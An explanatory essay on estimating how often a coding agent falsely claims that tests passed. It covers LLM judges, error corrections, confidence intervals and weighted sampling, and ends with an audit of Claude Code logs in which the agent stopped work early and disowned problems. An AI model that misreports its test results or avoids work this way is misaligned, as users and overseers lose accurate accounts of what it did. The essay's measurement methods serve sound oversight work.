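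The definition of a failure can change even when nobody means to revise it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs as good or bad while software turned their criteria into automatic checks. The model's task was to extract names from tweets. Grading changed the participants' criteria, which the team called criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades, and one twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent.

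Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they see outputs, and doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the question of how much of this was real drift and how much was a response to the particular outputs on the screen. Some themes became less common after people saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Similarly, someone labelling transcripts who has just seen ten crashed test commands may rewrite the definition of the failure around crashes and forget about outdated results.

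Both explanations are reasons to read a varied set of sessions early and freeze the definition before the count begins. If the readers start counting outdated results as failures halfway through, the failure rate will appear to rise even if the agent hasn't changed. When a later case exposes a real gap in the definition, the company should number the new version and relabel every session the change could affect.

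### Instructing and checking an LLM judge

People can't read 40,000 sessions a month, so the company might use an LLM judge, a language model that labels sessions from written instructions. The judge needs the frozen definition, the decisions on borderline cases and a few labelled examples. It should also cite the evidence for each label, which here means the agent's claim and any test commands that came before it. *CooperBench* required its language model to supply short supporting extracts with its labels, which makes the model's mistakes easier to find.

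Splitting the labelling task into smaller questions can help. An ordinary program can list the test commands in a log, while a language model finds claims about tests in the agent's messages. The practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly preferred code for exact checks, such as counts, and a language model for vaguer criteria.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two language models label 10,000 ChatGPT conversations for whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown it. When the models read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62. A second approach split the work into two steps. Models first tagged individual turns with signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and the two judges then saw only a summary of the tags. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84. But using the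 same summary removed many of the judges' chances to disagree, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were correct.

The instructions also have to cover unclear cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had the screening model keep borderline posts, but to reduce false alarms they told the scoring model to choose the lower of two scores when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

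To measure a judge's accuracy, people must label sessions that were not used to write its instructions. Comparing their labels with the judge's should give its sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it marks, and its specificity, which is the share of sound sessions it leaves unmarked. Running the judge repeatedly cannot replace this comparison, because a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had nine models score the same posts three times. Each model gave similar scores across runs, with weighted kappas of 0.81 to 0.98, but some reached only "fair" or "moderate" agreement with the human consensus.

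The check has to continue after the judge goes into use, because its model, its instructions and the traffic can all change. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model must first pass a test on items labelled by policy experts. People then check a random sample of each day's labels, and the company repeats the expert test on new items from time to time.

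### Why most marked sessions can be sound

Suppose the company's judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In the invented month, 320 of the 40,000 sessions really failed.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 288 | 32 | 320 |
| Sound sessions | about 794 | about 38,886 | 39,680 |
| All sessions | about 1,082 | about 38,918 | 40,000 |

The judge marks about 1,082 sessions as failures, but only 288 of them, or 27%, are real failures. This share, the judge's positive predictive value, is low because sessions without the failure outnumber those with it by 124 to one, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces far more false marks than correct ones. The judge marks 2.7% of all sessions, more than three times the true failure rate.

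Comparing marked shares over time does not solve the problem, because most marks are false alarms. If the failure rate halved to 0.4%, the marked share would fall only from 2.70% to 2.35%. Dobi and colleagues describe an optional correction for labelling errors, but say that Pinterest prefers to keep its main figure simple and monitor the error rates separately. For a fault as rare as the one in our invented example, an uncorrected figure would be badly misleading.

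The correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Marked sessions are either real failures that the judge caught or sound sessions that it marked by mistake:

marked share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

marked share = failure rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

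and solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the invented month, this is (0.02704 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.00704 / 0.88, or 0.8%. The formula recovers the true rate exactly because the example supplies the exact sensitivity and specificity. In practice, the company has only estimates of them, and small errors in specificity matter a great deal:

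| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.36% |
| 98% | 0.80% |
| 97.5% | 0.23% |
| 97% | below zero |

The correction subtracts the expected false alarms, about 2% of sessions without the failure, from the 2.7% of sessions marked as failures. An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate therefore moves the result by nearly 0.6 points, about 70% of the true failure rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the result only to 0.90%.

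*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. Suppose people label 1,000 sessions as sound and 100 as failing, and the judge wrongly marks 20 of the sound sessions as failures and catches 90 of the failing ones. The 95% interval for the failure rate then runs from 0 to about 1.7%. Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide the human labels between sound and failing sessions to make the interval as short as possible. Under their rule, the best split for this judge is about 16 sound sessions for every failing one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity.

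Failing sessions are hard to find, since 1,000 random sessions contain only about eight. Collecting them from user complaints could make the judge's measured sensitivity too high, because users complain about failures they noticed, and those may be easier for the judge to detect too.

The judge's error rates can also change when the company releases a new version of the agent. Suppose the new version writes longer summaries that confuse the judge, and specificity falls from 98% to 97.5%. If the company keeps using the old value, its estimate rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, although the agent fails as often as before. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of problem in real data. He measured judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the denominator of the correction). On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one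 model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can then reverse the comparison between them, as happened in one of the two subjects he examined.

Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with its uncertainty. This would expose large differences between versions of the coding agent. But J gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, and in the last example J falls only from 0.88 to 0.875, so for rare failures the company should also report specificity on its own.

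### Combining judge labels with human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of sessions, the judge labels everything, and the sample shows by how much the judge overcounts or undercounts:

failure rate = judge's rate in the remaining sessions − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample).

Suppose people label 2,000 random sessions and find 16 failures, while the judge marks 54 of the same sessions as failures. The judge overcounts by 38 in 2,000, or 1.9 percentage points. It marks 2.7% of the other 38,000 sessions, and subtracting the overcount gives an estimated failure rate of 0.8%. The method has no systematic error, however poor the judge is, provided the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

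It is not necessarily precise, though. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of these methods. Applied to the invented month, with 2,000 human labels on random sessions, they imply the following approximate margins around 0.8%:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.39 |
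| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.73 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.65 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±0.34 |

When a judge is right 98% of the time, adding its 38,000 labels makes the plain methods less precise than using the human labels alone. The judge errs on about 2% of sessions while only 0.8% fail, so its errors vary more from sample to sample than the failures do. PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.25, and the gain is modest, with a result as precise as one from about 2,570 human labels alone. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would reduce the margin of error of plain prediction-powered inference to ±0.21.

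Lee and colleagues reach a compatible result for the Rogan-Gladen correction. They derive the conditions under which the correction, even with unlimited judge labels, beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. At a failure rate of 0.8% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's specificity would have to exceed about 99.4%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, and none met the corresponding condition for that task. A judge on an easier benchmark did meet its condition.

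Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction because it can use human-labelled sessions whose share of failures differs from that of ordinary traffic. Suppose people label 100 sessions as failing and 100 as sound, and the judge marks 90 of the first group and 2 of the second as failures. The judge counts 92 failures instead of 100, which is four percentage points too low across the 200 sessions. Prediction-powered inference would add those four points to the judge's rate of 2.7% and report 6.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the two groups separately and still gives 0.8%, although 100 sound sessions are far too few to estimate the specificity precisely. The correction requires the judge to have the same error rates on the selected sessions as on ordinary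 ones.

Neither method corrects mistakes in the human labels. If the readers miss half of the false claims about tests, the estimate will leave them out too. The readers therefore have to agree with each other on the labels before using either method.

### False alarms in the public count

The same arithmetic applies to CLTR's count of incidents on X. Its scoring model gave 895 of the 183,420 screened posts (0.49%) a score of 5 or more. If none of the screened posts showed a real incident, a judge with a specificity of 99.5% would still mark about 917 of them, so false alarms alone could produce the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report a specificity or make this calculation.

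The 52-post check cannot rule this out. It measured agreement on a 10-point scale, using a weighted kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. The team chose the posts deliberately and included examples of each behaviour, so only some of the 52 were sound. Even if all 52 had been sound, a judge with a specificity of 99.5% would have had a 77% chance of raising no false alarms.

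None of this shows that the 895 hits are false. With a specificity of 99.99%, only about 18 would be. The trend also makes it unlikely that false alarms explain all the hits. Only about 0.2% of posts were marked in the first month, so if specificity stayed constant, false alarms could account for at most about 0.2% of all posts, or fewer than 400 of the 895 hits. They could account for more only if later posts were easier to mistake for incidents.

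CLTR could settle much of this without measuring specificity. If experts read 100 randomly chosen hits and confirmed 80, about 80% of the 895 would be real, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 71% to 87%.

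## How many sessions to examine and how to choose them

Once two readers label sessions consistently, the company has to decide how many of the month's 40,000 sessions to read. Suppose the readers check 1,000 random sessions and find false claims about tests in eight of them. The estimated failure rate is 0.8%, but another random 1,000 could contain five failures or eleven.

If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the number of failures in *n* sessions follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* failures is

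P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The last two factors give the chance of one particular arrangement of failing and sound sessions, and the fraction is the number of such arrangements. At a true failure rate of 0.8%, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 14% chance of containing exactly eight failures and a 79% chance of containing between five and eleven. In the other 21% of samples, the estimate would be 0.4% or lower, or 1.2% or higher.

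An exact confidence interval reverses this calculation. If the true rate were below 0.35%, fewer than 2.5% of samples would contain eight or more failures. If it were above 1.57%, fewer than 2.5% would contain eight or fewer. The 95% interval is therefore 0.35% to 1.57%, or roughly 140 to 630 failures among the month's 40,000 sessions. At the central estimate of 320 failures, users reported about one in 27, but the sample is compatible with anything from one in 12 to one in 52.

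The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many failures the readers find. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number, so eight failures give a margin of about ±69%. Narrowing it to ±25% takes about 61 failures, or 7,600 sessions. A margin of ±10% takes about 48,000 sessions, more than a month of traffic. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating software built on language models, recommends choosing the number of runs based on the precision needed and the cost, and rejects fixed rules such as always running a benchmark 100 times.

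### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the readers find no false claims in 1,000 sessions. The failure may still exist, but its rate is probably low. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of *n* sound sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 sessions, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 120 failures a month.

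The rule also gives the sample size needed for a good chance of seeing any failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%.

For medical trials that found no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends considering how thoroughly the researchers looked before applying the rule of three. Thoroughness matters for transcripts too, because if the readers recognise only half of the false claims, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%.

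### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory textbooks use an interval that relies on a normal approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / *n*).

For eight failures in 1,000 sessions, this gives 0.25% to 1.35%, lower at both ends than the exact interval. The formula calculates the margin from the observed rate, so a sample with unusually few failures produces both a low estimate and a narrow margin. With four failures, the interval ends at 0.79%, just below the true rate of 0.8%. About 10% of samples contain four failures or fewer. Another 0.8% of samples contain so many failures that the whole interval lies above the true rate. The interval's coverage, meaning the share of samples in which it contains the true rate, is therefore 89% instead of the intended 95%.

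Reading somewhat more sessions may not make a confidence interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the normal interval at a true rate of 0.5%. It is 94.5% with a sample of 591 but drops to 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, about 15% of samples of this size. Their interval just reaches 0.5% when the sample is 591 but falls just short of it at 592. Coverage recovers and drops again several times as the sample grows, and is still only 89.8% at 1,876.

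Here are four kinds of 95% interval for the coding agent:

| Method | 8 failures in 1,000 sessions | No failures in 1,000 sessions | Coverage at a true rate of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.25% to 1.35% | 0% to 0% | 89% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.35% to 1.57% | 0% to 0.37% | 97% |
| Wilson | 0.41% to 1.57% | 0% to 0.38% | 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.41% to 1.57% | 0.003% to 0.37% | 95% |

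When no failures are seen, the exact upper limit is 0.37%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error comes from *p* instead of the observed rate. Solving for the two limits gives the formula that *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) uses for a model's failure rates:

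[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96.

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the data were examined. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, and has the same effect as adding one session with the failure and one without it to the data. The Jeffreys prior has the effect of adding half a session of each kind. With eight failures, the choice between these priors makes little difference. With no failures, using the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform prior lowers the upper limit from 0.37% to 0.25%, so anyone reporting a Bayesian interval for a failure that did not appear in the sample should state the prior.

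Statisticians disagree about how far evaluators can rely on the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on this approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for it. They simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

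Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But when failures are rare, the approximation can give a poor interval even with many sessions, as it does with eight failures in 1,000 sessions. Their simulations included few rates this close to zero, so the 92.5% figure understates the problem.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, also does badly in their simulations. If the original sample has no failures, neither do the new ones, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions from simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. He recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and advises against the bootstrap at that size. For the coding agent, either the Wilson or the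 exact interval would do. The exact interval is somewhat wider, but its coverage never falls below 95% when sessions are independent.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the company releases a new version of the agent and hopes that it has halved the failure rate, from 0.8% to 0.4%. It wants a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal. The number of sessions it needs from each version is approximately

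*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. This comes to about 5,850 sessions per version, in which the readers would expect to find about 47 failures in the old version and 23 in the new one. Smaller changes cost much more to detect:

| Change in the failure rate | Sessions needed from each version |
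|---|---|
| 0.8% to 1.6% | 2,900 |
| 0.8% to 0.4% | 5,850 |
| 0.8% to 0.6% | 27,300 |

With only 1,000 sessions from each version, the company would have about a 21% chance of detecting that the rate had halved, and about a 15% chance of finding at least as many failures in the improved version as in the old one. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but his example involves two models that differ by three percentage points, while the coding agent improved by only 0.4 points.

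When a company can choose the prompts, it can save work by running both versions on the same ones. As Miller explains, this reduces the uncertainty if both versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In the concentrated version from earlier, 1% of prompts fail 80% of the time. If the update lowers that failure rate to 40%, running both versions once on each prompt requires about 2,740 prompts instead of 5,850. Pairing saves nothing if every prompt has the same small chance of failing, because no prompt is then harder than any other.

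### Stopping when the result looks good

The sample-size formula assumes that the company tests for a difference once, after collecting all the sessions. If it instead checks each time another 10% of the sessions come in, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Random variation can push the difference past the threshold at any check, and if the company stops there, later sessions can't correct the error.

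The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance. If the company needs to stop early when a new version is much worse, it can use a stricter threshold at each check. For ten equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 1% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Stopping at the first failure can distort a single rate even more. Suppose an engineer reads random logs until one contains a false claim, then divides one by the number of sessions read. If the true rate is 0.8%, this procedure gives an average estimate of 3.9%, because early failures produce very high estimates. The engineer could instead read until the *k*th failure and calculate (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sessions read. This estimate is correct on average for any *k* of at least two.

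### Many sessions from the same user

The formulas so far treat sessions as independent, but sessions from the same user may tend to fail together. If the sample contains *m* sessions from each user and the correlation between two sessions of the same user is *ρ*, the variance of the estimated rate increases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. At that correlation, if one of a user's sessions fails, another session by the same user has about an 11% chance of failing, compared with 0.8% for a session by a random user. A sample of 1,000 sessions from 50 users is then about as informative as 345 independent sessions. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.8% to 0.4% would take about 17,000 sessions per version.

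The company can avoid most of this loss by sampling sessions instead of users. If it draws 1,000 sessions at random from all 40,000, each sampled session has, on average, about 0.5 other sampled sessions from the same user, so the variance rises by only about 5%. Sampling whole users makes sense when the company wants to know how many people encounter the failure.

Miller found substantial clustering in published benchmarks. Accounting for it, rather than treating questions as independent, about tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but changed it by only 10% on another reading test. Miller's formula does not fully solve the problem in small samples, however. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

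Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which models attempted the same coding problems several times. An interval calculated by pooling all the attempts was about half as wide as it needed to be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as needed for performance on the fixed set.

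The concentrated version of the coding agent has the same difficulty. Suppose a tester runs 100 random prompts ten times each. Pooling the 1,000 runs gives a typical standard error of 0.28 percentage points. The correct standard error for estimating the failure rate on new prompts is 0.81 points, because the sample may contain several prompts that trigger the failure or none. It falls to about 0.13 points if the tester only wants the average failure rate over those 100 prompts, since the choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty.

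### Random, stratified and weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every session has the same chance of selection. The company can list all session identifiers for the month and have a program draw 1,000 at random. Taking the first 1,000 sessions of the month would be easier, but it would miss any change after the first day in the product or in what users do with it.

A stratified sample divides the sessions into groups before the draw. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 sessions were long enough for compaction, and that 5% of these failed, compared with 0.33% of the rest. That makes 200 failures in long sessions and 120 in the others. If the company reads 100 long sessions and 900 others, in line with their shares of traffic, the result is barely more precise than a simple random sample. It does better to read 300 long sessions and 700 others. It then has to weight the two rates by the groups'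 shares of traffic:

failure rate = 0.1 × rate in long sessions + 0.9 × rate in other sessions.

The readers would find about 17 failures in the 1,000 sessions. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1.7%, more than twice the true rate.

The company can also favour sessions that a detector considers suspicious. In the invented month, the LLM judge marked 1,082 sessions, of which 288 really failed, and missed 32 failures among the other 38,918. Suppose people read 300 random marked sessions and 700 random unmarked ones. Each marked session had a 300 in 1,082 chance of selection, so it represents 1,082/300, or 3.6, marked sessions. Each unmarked session represents 38,918/700, or 55.6. The general formula is

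estimated failures = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all failing sessions in the sample.

The readers would typically find 80 failures among the marked sessions, which represent about 288 failures. Among the unmarked sessions they would most often find none or one. With none, the estimated failure rate is 0.72%, and with one it is 0.86%. Over many samples the estimates average 0.8%. Here is how the three designs compare:

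| Design, with 1,000 sessions read | Failures found | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 8 | ±0.55 |
| 300 long sessions, 700 others | 17 | ±0.46 |
| 300 marked sessions, 700 unmarked | 80 | ±0.24 |

A less accurate judge makes the last estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people decide which sessions failed and the judge only affects which ones they read. If the judge also supplied the labels, the company would need to correct for its errors as before.

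The unmarked sessions are tedious to read because nearly all are sound, but without them the company would miss the 32 failures that the judge missed and couldn't estimate their number. The table's last margin is only a rough guide because one extra failure among the unmarked sessions raises the estimate by 0.14 points. This skews the estimates, so the true interval extends further above the estimate than below it. For failures rarer than about one in 10,000, this design also requires reading a very large number of sessions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method for such cases that learns to concentrate on failure-prone inputs.

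### How Pinterest samples content

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has used weighted sampling at Pinterest every day for over a year. It measures violations as a share of views, so an item with a million views counts for more than an item with ten.

Pinterest already has models that give each item a risk score. The system makes an item's chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

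The constant gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection, and items without a score are given a typical score. A language model then labels the sample without using the risk score as evidence. To estimate the share of views that went to violating items, the system first divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. It then adds up these values for the violating items and divides that sum by the total for all sampled items. For the coding agent, every session would count once, so the company could leave out the views.

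For three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues compared this design with one that ignored the risk score and sampled in proportion to views. With the same number of labels, the share of violations was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in the sample that used the risk score. They keep the actual rates confidential, so nobody outside the company can check how rare the violations were or how wide the intervals became.

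In a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% violated a policy. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score to choose the sample raised its share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Without the score, an equally narrow interval would require more than three times as many labels.

Favouring suspicious items too strongly made the estimate less precise. When the simulation raised the risk score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. Violating items with low risk scores were then very unlikely to be selected, so the few that were selected had enormous weights and could dominate the estimate.

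Dobi and colleagues detect this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of items when all weights are the same and falls as the weights become more uneven. In the extreme simulation, it was about 1% of the number of labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend favouring suspicious items only as much as needed to find enough violations.

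The risk scores can also become less accurate as content changes. When the simulation made the scores much worse at separating violations from other items, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size did not reflect this loss of precision, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a difference between two weeks if it is at least 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. This calculation assumes that each day's error is independent, and Dobi and colleagues call it a best case. They also find that labelling quality and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error, and more labels would reduce only the sampling error.

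### Why more complaints do not help

Reading only sessions with complaints or a thumbs-down takes much less work, but it can give the wrong failure rate even when the sample is large. Suppose users press the thumbs-down button in 1,000 sessions a month, 20 of which contain a false claim about tests. After a year, the company has 12,000 such sessions with 240 failures, which gives a rate of 2.0% and a 95% interval of roughly 1.8% to 2.3%. The true failure rate across all sessions is 0.8%, far outside that interval.

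The interval is a good estimate of how often sessions with a thumbs-down contain a false claim. Collecting more of these sessions makes the estimate more precise but does not move it closer to the rate in all sessions. Weighting the sample cannot correct this either, because sessions without a thumbs-down could not have been selected.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason they give for not relying on reports is that some users were looking for the prohibited content. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is when it becomes known only after a medicine goes on sale. The guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the earlier trials instead.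 That method can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is, because the upper bound from a small trial is high.

The company can still include complaints in a proper sample if it treats them as a separate group. It could read all 12 sessions that drew complaints, giving each a weight of 1, and a random 988 of the other 39,988, giving each a weight of about 40.5. This would barely narrow the interval, since only 12 of the month's 320 failures drew complaints.

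## Checking session logs for a change in the failure rate

Suppose complaints about the invented coding agent rise from 12 in May to 30 in June. The company can check its session logs for both months to see whether the failure rate also rose. Users who keep their own logs can try the same. In spring 2026, engineers did this with Claude Code and concluded that it had become much worse since February.

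### An audit of 6,852 session files

PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, made the conclusion public in early April in a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. By mid-April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users on several sites were exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed.

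*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the matching analysis in full. Claude produced it from the logs that Claude Code had saved on benvanik's computer. The logs cover January 30 to April 1 and contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command).

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
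|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. The audit's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first period and 97,000 in the third, so even the lowest interrupt rate is based on about 15 interrupts. But the changes could have causes other than a worse agent. For example, the user decides when to interrupt. After March 8, benvanik stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one at a time, and a person watching a single session has more opportunity to stop it.

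### A detector written after the failures

The audit includes counts from a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to stop working. The hook searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "not caused by my" and "good stopping point", and told the agent to continue if it found one. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and the audit lists zero firings before that date.

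benvanik says each phrase in the hook was a response to a specific incident in which the agent tried to stop too early. The complete hook therefore can't have been running before those incidents, and the audit doesn't mention a search of the earlier logs for the same phrases. Without that search, the count may be zero only because the hook didn't exist yet. The audit also lists six occasions before March 8, and 13 afterwards, when the user had to correct the agent for disowning a problem, so at least one of the behaviours was not new.

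Searching the old logs would have taken little effort and helped show whether the failure rate had changed. Between March 8 and 23, the hook fired about 1.5 times per 1,000 tool calls. At that rate, the 16,000 tool calls in the first period should have contained about 25 matches, so finding none would have been strong evidence of a change.

Someone would still have had to check the matches. The hook matches "existing bug", "next session" and "getting long" anywhere in a message, so it would fire on "I fixed the existing bug". Nobody reports how many of the 173 messages were attempts to avoid work. The total is also uncertain, since the audit's counts by category add up to 149 and its counts by day to 176. The hook also changes what it measures, because its instruction to continue affects the rest of the session.

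Other searches of Claude Code logs run into the same difficulty. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, looked for bugs that Claude had introduced and fixed before committing its work. Claude sometimes broke code on purpose to check that a test would fail. A pattern search could not distinguish these deliberate failures from real bugs, so someone had to read the surrounding messages.

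### How the work changed

In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions at a time, across ten projects. The audit's figures imply about 80 edits a day in the first period and 930 a day between March 8 and 23.

His table of requests to the model shows an even larger increase, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, or about 80-fold. He attributes part of this to the expansion and part to a failing agent that had to redo its work. But the same table lists 5,608 user prompts for February. If each prompt led to at least one request, most of February's requests are missing from the count, and the true increase was at most about 21-fold. In the table, he notes missing data only for January, most of whose logs Claude had deleted. There is therefore little basis for dividing the 80-fold rise between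 expansion and redone work.

A different mix of work can change the number of reads per edit even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose it reads eight files for each edit to unfamiliar code and one for each edit to code it has just written. If 80% of edits are to unfamiliar code, the average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1, or 6.6 reads per edit. If the share falls to 14%, the average is 2.0. The audit reported these same two averages for its first and third periods. A shift that large in the mix probably didn't happen, but the published tables combine all the projects, so a reader can't tell how much of the decline came from the mix. Separate figures for the two parts of the project that he was already working on in February would have answered much of this objection.

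Delegation could also have contributed. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for jobs such as research and code review. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, a program that checks only the main agent's history will count the file as unread.

Dividing by exposure can make a decline look larger. There were six corrections before March 8 and 13 after it, about twice as many. But the audit's word counts cover 7,348 prompts before that date and only 3,975 after it, so corrections per prompt rose fourfold. Corrections per tool call rose about two and a half times. The company with the coding agent should choose the unit before it sees which one shows the largest change.

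### The dispute over reduced thinking

The audit attributed the decline to thinking, the text a model writes to itself before it acts or replies. Claude Code began leaving this text out of its logs in early March, and the share of thinking blocks without the text rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58% on March 8 and 100% on March 12. benvanik linked this removal to the decline in quality, which another report had also dated to March 8.

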